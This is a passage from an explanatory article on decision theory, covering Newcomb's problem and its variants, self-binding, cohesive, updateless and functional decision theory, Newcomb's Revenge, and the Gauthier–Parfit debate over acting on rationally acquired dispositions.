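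Something similar happens in Allan Gibbard and William Harper's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. Whatever an EDT agent sees in the boxes, taking both is worth $1,000 more than taking one, so it takes both. The predictor expects this and usually leaves out the $1 million. Before seeing the boxes, the agent would therefore bind itself to take only the box that might hold the million, whatever it saw.

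In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells describes a variant in which the agent may look inside the opaque box for free, or pay a fee to choose without looking. An EDT agent knows that it will take both boxes if it looks and one box if it doesn't. With a 90% reliable predictor, it would average $101,000 if it looks and $900,000 if it doesn't. It would therefore pay up to $799,000 not to look, even though, by a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good, it is always rational to gather free evidence before deciding. A CDT agent would look, and then take both boxes whatever it saw.

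CDT and EDT also differ in when it becomes too late to bind oneself. Meacham considers a predictor who made the forecast before the agent was born. A CDT agent can never influence this forecast, so it never has a reason to bind itself to taking one box. An EDT agent that hasn't seen the contents does have a reason, since binding itself is still evidence that the million is there. But an EDT agent whose initial beliefs already include what is in the boxes will also take both, because it never had a chance to bind itself before it knew.

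In another case, which Meacham takes from Arntzenius, the Yankees and the Red Sox play ten baseball games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win.

An EDT agent backs the Red Sox whichever announcement it hears. If it hears that it will win, it prefers winning $2 to $1, and if it hears that it will lose, it prefers losing $1 to $2. Its average result per game is (0.1 × 2) − (0.9 × 1) = −$0.70, or −$7 over the series. A CDT agent ignores the announcement because it doesn't affect which team wins. It backs the Yankees every time and averages +$7 over the series. Before the first announcement, an EDT agent would pay up to $14 to bind itself to always bet on the Yankees.

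Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'*, object that the example is subtly incoherent. It at least needs restrictions on who may play. Suppose someone would back the Red Sox on hearing "win" and the Yankees on hearing "lose". If the Yankees are going to win, either announcement would be false. Meacham's version excludes such bettors.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long asked two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis replies for the causal side that two-boxers never had a chance at the million, because the riches were "reserved for the irrational". A good enough predictor can reward people in advance for choosing irrationally, and irrational people will then be richer.

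Lewis admits that this doesn't refute the one-boxers. He imagines a predictor who announces that it will put a million in the box for anyone about to make the choice that is irrational by EDT. Anyone who believed the announcement would expect a million from making that choice, which would make it rational by EDT. Such a predictor is therefore impossible, so one-boxers can consistently deny that anyone can predictably reward irrationality in this way. Lewis calls this a standoff.

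Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, has a one-boxer and a two-boxer argue about which comparison is fair. With a predictor who is 90% reliable, the average winnings over many rounds are:

| | If the million is there 90% of the time, as one-boxers find | If the million is there 10% of the time, as two-boxers find |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Take both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

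The one-boxer compares her $900,000 with the two-boxer's $101,000. The two-boxer calls this unfair because the one-boxer had more money in front of her, and says people should compare choices within a column. The two-boxer also brings up Fred, who saw a million in a transparent box, left the $1,000 behind and still ended up richer than either of them. The one-boxer agrees that Fred was wrong to leave the money, but says he had different evidence and so faced a different choice.

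In Newcomb's problem, an agent that can still influence the prediction can affect what is in the opaque box as well as choose which boxes to take. CDT and EDT agree that such an agent should commit itself to taking only one box. Wells compares the predictor to an observer who puts a million in the box for people with blue eyes. Blue-eyed people get rich even if they choose badly, and a green-eyed person has no reason to copy their choices. But a green-eyed person who could change eye color before the observer arrived would have an excellent reason to do so.

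In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) criticizes the defense that two-boxers never had the opportunity to get more than they did. He argues that this defense is unavailable to anyone who accepts the usual philosophical view of Frankfurt cases, in which somebody stands ready to intervene if the agent is about to choose differently.

Wells accepts that people who decide better should end up richer if everyone has the same opportunities, and offers a case where EDT fails this test. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 bill that its owner must pay. The agent can take the box for free or, pointlessly, buy it for $3,000. A predictor forecasts which it will do, then sets a light:

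| | Forecast: takes it for free | Forecast: buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Check in the box | Light on | On or off by coin toss |
| Bill in the box | On or off by coin toss | Light off |

The agent may look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. Suppose the predictor is perfect. An EDT agent that sees the light on reasons that buying means the box holds the check, for a gain of $3,000, while taking the box for free leaves a one in three chance of the bill and averages about $2,667. If the light is off, buying averages about −$3,667, while taking the box for free means a certain loss of $4,000. So an EDT agent that looks will buy the box either way and lose $2,000 on average. It prefers to pay the $2,000 and take the box for free without looking, which averages −$1,000 including the fee. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free and averages +$1,000. An EDT agent would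 do just as well if it could bind itself in advance to look and then take the box for free.

Meacham attributes to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne the principle that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. This would excuse EDT's losses with the transparent boxes and the baseball bets, but not CDT's loss to a predictor who made the forecast before the agent was born, since binding wouldn't help there. Meacham and Wells both reject the principle. In Wells's case, CDT agents do better than EDT agents even though they can't bind themselves either, so the inability to bind oneself can't explain the difference.

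Ahmed's reply, *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which EDT agents do worse than CDT agents with the same opportunities. Ahmed argues that the example could be read as any of four different problems, and that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each.

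## Decision rules that recommend themselves

CDT and EDT agents would sometimes pay to have their later choices made in a way that their own theory forbids. Many philosophers see this as a flaw in the theories, and several have proposed rules whose followers would not want to do this.

### An exact test

Meacham turns Skyrms's remark that choosing a decision method is itself a decision problem into an exact test. A comprehensive strategy, as before, gives an act for every decision problem. A perspective is a set of probabilities together with a utility function. For any decision rule and perspective, one can work out two sets of strategies:

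- those that describe how a follower of the rule might actually choose
- those with the highest expected value by the rule's own way of calculating it

The rule is self-recommending from that perspective if the strategies in the first set also belong to the second.

Asking whether a decision rule recommends itself tests its consistency, and a bad rule can pass. In simple cases, for example, the rule of always picking the option with the lowest expected value recommends itself. But a rule that fails the test has a problem by its own standard, and that is harder to dismiss than an objection based on a rival theory.

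Meacham excludes three kinds of agent for whom almost any sensible rule would fail to recommend itself. One has seen a coin land heads but knows she will forget this before she can bet on it. By her present probabilities, always betting on heads beats following EDT, but only because she will have worse information when she chooses. Another cares about everyone's happiness now but expects to care only about money later. The third is an alcoholic who would do best to visit the bar and not drink, but expects to give in if she goes. Strategies are ranked as if she would carry them out, so the ranking puts first a plan she has good reason to avoid. Meacham therefore tests rules only on agents who expect to revise their probabilities properly as they learn, keep the same utilities and almost certainly follow the rule. This also excludes the present-biased agents who want to bind themselves to a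 savings plan, since the weights they give to costs and benefits will change.

CDT and EDT still fail to recommend themselves. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an EDT agent that hasn't yet looked inside ranks taking one box far above its own strategy of taking both. In Satan's Apple, a CDT agent accepts every piece, though by CDT's own standard it would do far better to stop after 100.

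### Is the inability to bind to blame?

Both theories would pass if the test covered only agents who can bind themselves. This restriction would be fair under a principle from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, which Meacham calls the Binding Principle. Under that principle, bad results don't count against a theory if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves.

The principle needs a restriction, which Meacham credits to Elga. Suppose a rule requires agents to maximize expected value if they can bind themselves and to minimize it if they can't. The rule has awful results only for agents who can't bind themselves, but nobody would excuse those results. The principle should therefore apply only to rules that depend on nothing besides the agent's current probabilities, utilities and options.

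Meacham's argument against the principle starts from a different problem for CDT. In Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus, a man knows that Death will be waiting for him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and that Death chose the city by reliably predicting where he would go. Under CDT, as soon as he settles on one city, the other looks better. Some philosophers reply that he could toss a coin that Death can't predict, which would give him an even chance of survival. Decision theorists call such a randomized choice a mixed act. A defender of CDT might say that this problem doesn't matter, because it arises only for people who can't perform mixed acts.

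Meacham finds this implausible. A man with an unpredictable coin is in a different and much better situation, so his prospects have no bearing on what a man without one should do. Omniscience would also help, but that is no reason to ignore a rule's bad results for people who aren't omniscient. Binding also gives an agent extra options, which changes the problem in the same way. Meacham does accept a weaker principle, that a bad result doesn't count against a rule if no rule could avoid it without binding. This doesn't help CDT or EDT, because other rules do avoid their bad results.

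The analogy persuades only those who already reject the defense that appeals to mixed acts. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz has some sympathy for the view that ideally rational agents need to be able to bind themselves, and has defended the corresponding view about randomizing. But Schwarz doesn't think this makes one-boxing a rational choice, because a bound agent would be carrying out an earlier plan, like an automaton, and would no longer be deciding anything when it took the box.

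An agent that can rewrite its own code can bind itself to a decision rule, so it has less need of the excuse that binding wasn't an option. It still can't bind itself before it exists or before it has thought of doing so.

### Cohesive decision theory

To show that a rule can avoid these results without binding, Meacham constructs one. Under cohesive decision theory, an agent does what it would have bound itself to do at the start if it had been able to. It values each comprehensive strategy *s* by

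CoEU(*s*) = Σ P₀(*w* if *s*) × u₀(*w*)

Here P₀ and u₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities, and the sum runs over every way *w* the world might turn out. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act that strategy assigns to its present situation. Eve may therefore stop after some large number of pieces, even if she has no special willpower and never planned to stop.

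The rule always uses the agent's initial probabilities and utilities, even after the agent has learned more. Learning still affects what the agent does, because a strategy can call for different acts in different states of belief. For example, it can include taking an umbrella whenever rain seems likely.

It isn't obvious which probabilities count as initial. The first ones an agent happened to have seem an arbitrary choice, so Meacham prefers the ones it ought to have if it had no evidence. It is also hard to test whether the rule recommends itself, because Meacham's test assumes a rule that depends only on the agent's current state, and this one depends on its past. A second version, which uses current utilities and the agent's current estimate of its initial probabilities, fits the test better.

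The rule has its own odd results. Under it, the alcoholic should go to the bar, because the strategy of going and not drinking has the highest value if she carries it out. If P₀ works as in EDT, the agent leaves $1,000 in a transparent box even when it can see that the other box holds a million. If P₀ works as in CDT, the agent treats even a prediction made before it existed as fixed, so it takes both boxes.

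### Updateless decision theory

Computer programmers and others on the online forum LessWrong arrived at a similar rule by thinking about software. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which the *Timeline of decision theory* dates to August 2009, Wei Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has its own source code and a string of data containing all its memories and sensory input, and it must return an output. This post led to updateless decision theory (UDT).

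McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a version that chooses between whole input-output mappings. For every mapping *f*, the algorithm computes

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

where M(*f*, *E*) is the weight it gives to outcome *E* if it implements *f*, and U(*E*) is the utility of *E*. This calculation doesn't depend on any input. When an input arrives, the algorithm looks up what the best mapping gives for it. The general method is policy selection, and what it holds fixed is the agent's prior, meaning its beliefs before any input.

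Transparent boxes show how this works. Suppose a predictor who is right 99% of the time fills the second box if she forecasts that the agent will leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. There are four policies:

| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |
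| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |

The second policy is best, so an updateless agent that sees a full box leaves the $1,000. CDT and EDT agents would both take it.

The difference is even sharper in counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced on the forum a few months before Wei Dai's post. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she pays the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of (½ × 10,000) − (½ × 100) = $4,950. After tails, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that CDT and EDT agents would see the value of agreeing beforehand but refuse when asked. They therefore have an incentive to modify themselves, which an updateless agent lacks because it already pays.

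Choosing a whole policy can also help copies of a program coordinate. Suppose two copies receive the labels 1 and 2, and each wins $10 if one picks A and the other picks B. If each copy chooses an action only for its own label, it has to guess what the program does with the other label. If both choose between whole policies and break ties in the same way, they can settle on "A for 1, B for 2" and win.

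*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests policy choice in a working program. The program chooses a probability of one-boxing and is given the payoffs, which make one-boxing the better policy if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. Over 1,000 episodes at each level of predictor accuracy, it consistently found the best policy. The experiment supplied a model in which the prediction depends on the policy, so it shows that such a rule can be implemented, but not how an agent would discover that dependence.

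### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats a decision procedure as a mathematical function that turns beliefs and observations into an act. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Similarly, a predictor with an accurate model of an agent computes the same function as the agent. The paper says that the prediction and the act both "subjunctively depend" on that function.

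A functional decision theory (FDT) agent chooses the act *a* with the highest

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

V is utility, *x* is what the agent has observed, P is its probabilities, and G is a graph of what depends on what. The "do" means that the agent sets the function's output directly, updates whatever depends on it, and holds everything else fixed. The formula for CDT is similar, but the agent sets its physical act instead and updates only the effects of that act.

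FDT and EDT disagree in a case devised by Skyrms. A lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. EDT agents abstain because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. FDT agents smoke, since the lesion doesn't depend on what their decision function returns, but they still take one box in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a CDT agent that could bind itself in advance would likewise commit to one-boxing but not to abstaining from smoking.

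An FDT agent also handles observations unusually. Suppose a blackmailer, like the researcher with the virus, sends a threatening letter only if she predicts payment. Ignoring the letter would cost the agent $1,000,000, and paying costs $1,000. If she wrongly predicts payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse, refusers lose $900 on average, less than the $1,000 that payers lose. The agent therefore refuses even after receiving the letter, when refusing is certain to cost it $1,000,000. It would pay if her error rate were above 0.1%.

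Yudkowsky and Soares think the correct decision theory should recommend its own use, and they argue that functional decision theory (FDT) does. Even after receiving a blackmail letter, an FDT agent wouldn't want to switch to causal decision theory (CDT), because it reasons that if its algorithm were one that switched, it would be blackmailed more often.

These rules differ mainly in what they treat as settled when they compare options:

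| Rule | What the agent compares | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | Acts | Everything the act doesn't cause |
| Cohesive decision theory | Comprehensive strategies | Its initial probabilities and utilities |
| Updateless decision theory | Input-output mappings | Its beliefs before any input |
| Functional decision theory | Outputs of its decision function | Everything that doesn't depend on the output |

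Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, which brings it close to UDT. They admit that nobody yet knows how to work out the graph G from observation. The agent has to suppose that a function returns something it doesn't return, which is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7337. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT agents reasoned as mathematicians do in proofs by contradiction, they could conclude both that two-boxing would leave the box empty and that it would leave a million there. Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses *a*, which involves nothing impossible.

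That change would matter, because FDT evaluates more than the agent's own disposition. In one of Schwarz's examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children in this position, he would probably not exist, which he considers worse than being miserable. So an FDT agent has the children and is miserable, even though his choice doesn't cause his own birth. A CDT agent in his place would have a better life.

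### Newcomb's Revenge

No rule can do best in every possible situation. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (2021) shows how to construct a counterexample to any decision theory. The agent chooses between a transparent box and an opaque box, and the setup depends on which one the theory recommends. Followers of the theory get $1,000 if it recommends the transparent box and nothing if it recommends the opaque one. But when it recommends the transparent box, someone who follows another theory may be right to take the opaque one.

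Schwarz's version of this difficulty is closer to the dispute about one-boxing. In Newcomb's Revenge, the boxes look the same as in Newcomb's problem and the agent has the same options, but a demon has tried to predict what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem itself. She has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent would take both boxes there, and nothing if it would take one. Everyone, including followers of FDT, should take both boxes in the Revenge. If the demon predicts perfectly, people who would one-box in Newcomb's problem then get $1,000, and people who would two-box get $1,001,000.

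Suppose an agent will face one of the two problems and has to choose its disposition now. Let *q* be the probability that it will face Newcomb's problem.

- one-boxing disposition: 1,000,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*)
- two-boxing disposition: 1,000*q* + 1,001,000(1 − *q*)

The two are equal when *q* = 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 0.5003. The one-boxing disposition is better only if Newcomb's problem is at least about as likely as the Revenge:

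| Chance of Newcomb's problem | One-boxing disposition | Two-boxing disposition |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $400,600 | $601,000 |
| 50% | $500,500 | $501,000 |
| 60% | $600,400 | $401,000 |

The predictors' accuracy makes little difference. If both are right only 60% of the time, the threshold rises to about 0.5013.

This is a problem for anyone who commits to one-boxing without considering what else they might face. Schwarz attributes this kind of advance commitment to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. The problem is less serious for cohesive decision theory and UDT, which compare strategies across every situation the agent might meet. An agent following either rule would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if it initially thought the Revenge more likely. Whether these rules favor one-boxing therefore depends on the agent's initial beliefs about who will be predicting it and why.

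Yudkowsky and Soares mention a mind reader who pays agents for being two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, and they grant that FDT agents would lose to her. They claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behavior in the problem at hand. The Revenge isn't fair in this sense. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no precise definition of fairness. For example, a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of a particular FDT agent depends only on behavior but seems rigged against that agent.

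Schwarz sees no relevant difference between the two demons, since each pays people for having a certain disposition. Defenders of CDT can also call Newcomb's original problem unfair, because the payoff depends on the contents of a box, which the agent can't influence. However, an agent can earn the million in Newcomb's problem through its predictable choice in that problem, while no way of choosing in the Revenge would earn it. Even so, an agent that wants as much money as possible has no reason to ignore unfair problems it expects to face.

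### How common is each?

One reader of Schwarz's post replied that people face Newcomb-like problems all the time but hardly ever face revenge. People often decide whether to trust someone by judging their character, and a trustworthy person gives up small gains from cheating in return for larger gains from being trusted. Parfit's hitchhiker is the extreme case. If this is right, *q* is far above one half.

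Schwarz answered that the argument may rest on an oversimplified picture of what people want. People care about others, their own integrity and their reputation, and once these are part of their utility function, the problem they face may no longer resemble Newcomb's. Schwarz had earlier used the same point to argue that CDT agents can get the benefits of trust. Suppose two prisoners who are clones each serve one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. The total is two years if both stay silent and ten otherwise, so a prisoner who cares equally about both sentences loses nothing by staying silent and gains if the clone does too. Similarly, a CDT agent with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer. To build a successful agent, Schwarz would therefore give it CDT and some concern for others. It would still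 take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which Schwarz thinks practically never arises.

Neither side has counted how often such cases occur. Neal agrees that even realistic versions of Newcomb's problem are unlikely ever to take place, for practical, ethical and financial reasons. The broader claim about trust is more plausible, but it supports being trustworthy without settling whether trustworthiness should come from an agent's decision rule or from its goals. A selfish agent would have to modify itself to acquire a concern for others, and FDT is supposed to make such changes unnecessary.

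The two sides also measure success differently. Yudkowsky and Soares count how a rule affects which situations an agent gets into, so they credit FDT agents for never receiving blackmail. Schwarz thinks it somewhat more adequate to compare how agents do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. By that measure, selfish CDT agents generally do better, since someone who has already received the blackmail letter loses less by paying.

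### When decision theories can be ranked

Sjölander considers a policy-maker who can influence how a whole population makes decisions, perhaps through education, and wants to know which theory to promote. The score of a theory *d* is E(U(*d*)), the average utility if everyone followed it.

The ranking results need two assumptions. The agents' models must be correct wherever their theory relies on them, and the theory *d* that an agent follows must affect the agent's utility only through the act *a* it leads to, so that U(*a*, *d*) = U(*a*). CDT then scores at least as well as any theory that gives everyone the same act, which under these assumptions includes EDT.

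A theory that Sjölander calls personal decision theory scores at least as well as any other. Its followers maximize their own utility instead of an average for the population. If smoking would benefit 60% of people and harm the rest, CDT in Sjölander's sense has everyone smoke, and 60% end up better off. Under personal decision theory, only those 60% smoke, so everyone gets the outcome that is better for them. This result relies on the strong assumption that agents know exactly how an act would affect them.

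The second assumption can fail in ordinary life. Sjölander suggests that following CDT might make people excessively introspective and so less happy, whatever they chose. It also fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can detect the agent's theory. Let Δ be how much more likely she is to forecast two-boxing if everyone follows CDT than if everyone follows EDT. CDT scores higher only if

Δ < 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001

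With the 95% reliable predictor from the earlier comparison, Δ is 0.9 and EDT is well ahead. The same method gives the opposite ranking in the Revenge, where everyone takes both boxes and CDT is ahead by 1,000,000 × Δ, or $900,000. When other people respond to the theory itself, a ranking requires information about how they respond.

### From decision theory to commitment

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Will MacAskill observes that many people in the LessWrong community take functional decision theory (FDT) very seriously, while academic decision theorists do not. A more recent post on the forum, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, suggests that the two groups are answering different questions. On its account, decision theory is about which choices are rational, while FDT and updateless decision theory (UDT) are better understood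 as accounts of what an agent should commit itself to, including choices that will be irrational when the time comes. The post proposes a "great commitment", made as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed oneself to.

It tests the idea on a case adapted from MacAskill. The last person in the universe has to take one of two boxes. The right box holds a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. A predictor, now long dead, put a real bomb in the left box if he predicted that the person would take the right box on seeing a bomb in the left one. Otherwise, he put nothing there. He errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The person looks and sees the real bomb in the left box.

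Taking the left box is the better policy in advance unless burning to death is about a trillion trillion times worse than cleaning up glitter. An FDT agent therefore takes it and dies. Cohesive decision theory seems to give the same result, and the choice is rational on both theories. On the commitment view, the choice is terrible, and the person makes it out of loyalty to an earlier self who was right to make the commitment and was then extraordinarily unlucky. Whether anyone could keep such a commitment is a psychological question.

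The post describes the great commitment as good by definition, which is safe only while its content is unspecified. Once it includes one-boxing, its value depends on *q*, as the Revenge shows. The commitment also can't influence predictions of the agent made before it, which is the problem that son of CDT has with Sunday's predictor. The post replies that nobody has predicted a human in enough detail for this to matter.

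Another difficulty is that earlier selves know less, so an agent that always does what it would once have committed itself to may be stuck with a plan based on ignorance. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) try to give some weight to later information, but the post expresses doubt that this works.

Wei Dai, commenting on the post, was reluctant to accept that people should force their future selves to be irrational. He thought accepting this would mean giving up too early on finding an account of rationality under which an agent should always do what is rational.

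## Is it rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire?

The traveler in Parfit's desert gains $999,000 by becoming someone who will pay the driver. Once he is home, he hands over $1,000 and gets nothing for it. It is easy to confuse the claim that making himself disposed to pay had the highest expected value with the claim that paying is rational once he has the disposition. Hardly anyone who writes about such cases denies that he should become trustworthy if he can. But Parfit and the philosopher David Gauthier, who began arguing in 1975 that it is then rational to pay, had a long dispute over that second claim.

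### The farmer who is leaving for Florida

Gauthier's fullest statement of his later view is in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), a paper about promises and threats. In it he adapts a story from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ripe next week and his neighbor's two weeks from now. Both would do better bringing in the two harvests together than working alone. But the farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, and he doesn't care about his neighbor. Once she has helped him, helping her in return would only leave him worse off. She can see this, so she won't help him, and they both harvest alone.

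If we borrow the payoffs from another of Gauthier's examples, harvesting alone is worth 5 to the farmer, exchanging help is worth 8, and getting help without returning it is worth 10. He is a poor liar and his neighbor is a good judge of sincerity, so he needs to assure her sincerely that he will help. He can't do that if he expects to have sufficient reason not to help when the time comes, so he can't set out to get the 10. The best course of action he can choose is to give the assurance and keep it.

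Gauthier imagines an objector who wants to keep the standard view, under which an act is rational if it has the best expected consequences from that moment on. The objector might suggest that the farmer give his assurance a lot of weight now and less later. But the farmer can foresee the change, so his assurance still wouldn't be sincere. As a last resort, the objector says the farmer should talk himself into the false belief that returning the help will be rational.

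Gauthier finds nothing inconsistent in this, but asks why anyone should call the more useful way of deliberating irrational. On his account, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible. Its effects include both the acts it leads to and those it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. An act is rational if it results from rational deliberation, so the farmer acts rationally when he helps.

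The dispute depends largely on an analogy between acts and beliefs. A false belief can be useful, but its usefulness doesn't make it true. Gauthier's objector thinks that acts should be judged by their consequences as beliefs are judged by their truth, so a useful disposition can produce mistaken acts. Gauthier denies that particular acts have a separate standard of this kind.

He doesn't think people should keep every promise. He calls an assurance foolish if keeping it would leave the agent worse off than giving none. Someone who promises to meet a friend, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, may break the promise. Someone who offers $100 for an object that the owner would have sold for $50 has to pay the $100 if the object is worth that much to the buyer. The buyer could have offered less, but he is no worse off than if he had offered nothing.

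### The robber and the drug

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit replies with a case based on an idea of Schelling's. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he unlocks his safe. Giving in is dangerous too, because the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him insane. Threats no longer work on him and he is in no state to call the police, so the robber has little to gain by staying or killing anyone.

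While the drug affects him, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them and beats his children because he loves them. Parfit calls this rational irrationality, meaning that it was rational for the man to take the drug and so make himself act irrationally.

Gauthier answered that the crazy acts are useful because they convince the robber that threats are pointless. Parfit therefore changes the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The acts now have only bad effects, but they still result from a disposition that benefits the man, so they are rational by Gauthier's principle. Parfit finds this very hard to believe. He notes that even Hume required a rational agent to be trying to achieve its aims.

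A defender of Gauthier might say that the principle should cover only ways of deliberating, and that the drugged man is hardly deliberating. This reply would weaken the objection, but Gauthier didn't make it. He accepted that the drugged man's acts were rational and concluded that ordinary ideas about rationality are sometimes mistaken.

Gauthier also argued from nuclear deterrence, claiming that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliating, the acts it requires can't be irrational. Lewis had agreed that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but denied that retaliating would be. Parfit sides with Lewis. The man in the robbery needs the drugged state to protect him, and what he does in that state is an unwelcome side effect. One can accept a side effect as part of the best available package without approving of it. This account fits the burned manuscripts well but the farmer less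 well, since he can't sincerely give his assurance without also intending to help.

### The bomb and the coconut

Parfit's other main case involves someone who can still think clearly. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One has a bomb and has made herself someone who always carries out her threats, so she can force the other to work as her slave. He frees himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats, because she would then gain nothing by threatening him. Then, in a momentary lapse, she threatens to blow them both up unless he gives her a coconut.

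Suppose freedom is worth 100 to him, slavery 10 and death 0, and the chance of such a lapse is 5%. Becoming a threat-ignorer had an expected value of 95, compared with 10 for staying as he was. But when she asks for the coconut, refusing is worth 0 and giving in at least 10. Is it rational to refuse?

Parfit distinguishes three forms of Gauthier's principle, which give different answers. The table also covers a variant in which the man would already have died if he hadn't become a threat-ignorer, and a promise that someone could profitably break in secret.

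| Acting on a disposition is rational if the agent has reason to believe that... | Refusing the coconut | Refusing it when the disposition once saved his life | Keeping the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| acquiring it would pay (judged at the time) | Rational | Rational | Rational |
| acquiring it has paid, taking his life as a whole | Not rational | Rational | Rational |
| having it is paying now | Not rational | Not rational | Not rational |

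Gauthier once accepted that the man should die rather than give up the coconut. He later moved to the principle in the middle row, under which nobody has to stick to a disposition that has turned out to be a mistake. Parfit aims his variant at this later principle. The disposition has benefited the man overall, since he would otherwise have died long ago, so under the principle he should still refuse. Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed, so the man would soon be free if he gave up the coconut. Gauthier must then agree that the man should try to lose his disposition. Parfit asks how it can still be rational to act on the disposition if it would be irrational to keep it.

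The principle in the bottom row avoids the disaster, but it no longer supports keeping promises. Being trustworthy benefits the farmer while he is negotiating, but by the time he has to return the help, he would be better off not being trustworthy, at least for long enough to break his word.

Gauthier might reply that a truly trustworthy person is unable to break a promise, and that nobody can be required to do the impossible. Parfit answers that the same would then be true of the man with the coconut. Having a disposition too strong to overcome may excuse the man from some kinds of criticism, but it doesn't make it rational for him to get himself killed.

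Gauthier's 1994 test is close to the middle row, since keeping a commitment passes only if it leaves the agent better off than never having made one. He admits that single threats nearly always fail, because someone who has to carry out a threat suffers both what it was meant to prevent and the loss from retaliating. He therefore partly withdrew his earlier defense of deterrence. A firm may rationally punish a rival's price cut at a loss if its general policy of doing so has left it better off overall. Carrying out an "apocalyptic" threat can never be rational, because the agent would lose more than the policy had gained. But this limit doesn't deal with Parfit's variant, because a man whose policy once saved his life can later die from following it and still be better off than if he had never adopted it.

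The 1994 test also prevents some gains. Suppose the farmer has an 80% chance of getting 8 from exchanging help, and otherwise gets 0. The exchange is worth 6.4 to him on average, compared with 5 for working alone. But if he is unlucky, keeping his word will leave him worse off than if he had never given it, so by Gauthier's test he should break it. The only assurance he can sincerely give is to help if he is lucky. His neighbor refuses, because that assurance is worth 8 to her and she gets 9 by working alone. Gauthier suggests that the farmer could include the assurance in a wider policy of taking such risks. But he concedes that no account of reasons can make an agent's life go best as judged from every point in time.

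### Kagan's objection

The original version of Gauthier's argument began from the standard self-interest theory. He claimed that people who accept this theory would do better if they accepted his instead, so they should change their minds by the standard of the self-interest theory. He concluded that his own theory was true.

In a letter to Parfit, the philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out a flaw in this argument. The self-interest theory and Gauthier's theory contradict each other, so if the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the self-interest theory is false, it doesn't matter what it would be rational to believe by its standard. Either way, the argument doesn't support Gauthier's theory.

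Gauthier's later argument doesn't assume the self-interest theory, but Parfit thinks the underlying problem remains. If a belief would be good for someone, that gives them a practical reason to acquire it, but it isn't evidence that the belief is true. Suppose a demon rewards people for believing that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. Nobody would conclude from the reward that the belief was true. Gauthier agreed that a belief about rationality could be false even if a demon rewarded people for holding it.

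The objection would also apply to somebody who reasoned that, because CDT agents would rewrite themselves to follow another rule, that rule must be correct. Soares and Fallenstein don't argue this way in their recent work on decision theory, since they also reject the rule that a CDT agent would adopt.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue against CDT from the premise that the correct theory would recommend itself. They suppose that CDT is correct, note that CDT agents would then have reason to stop using it, and reject the supposition. This argument survives Kagan's objection because it doesn't rely on CDT to support a rival. But Yudkowsky and Soares report that Burgess and Joyce, both causal decision theorists, deny the premise and hold that it can be rational to decide inconsistently over time. Parfit would deny the premise too, since he thinks any good theory should allow that irrationality is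 sometimes beneficial. If the demon paid people to give up whatever theory was correct, a correct theory based on expected value would imply that they should give it up. The premise therefore needs to exclude such demons, as Yudkowsky and Soares try to do by considering only fair problems.

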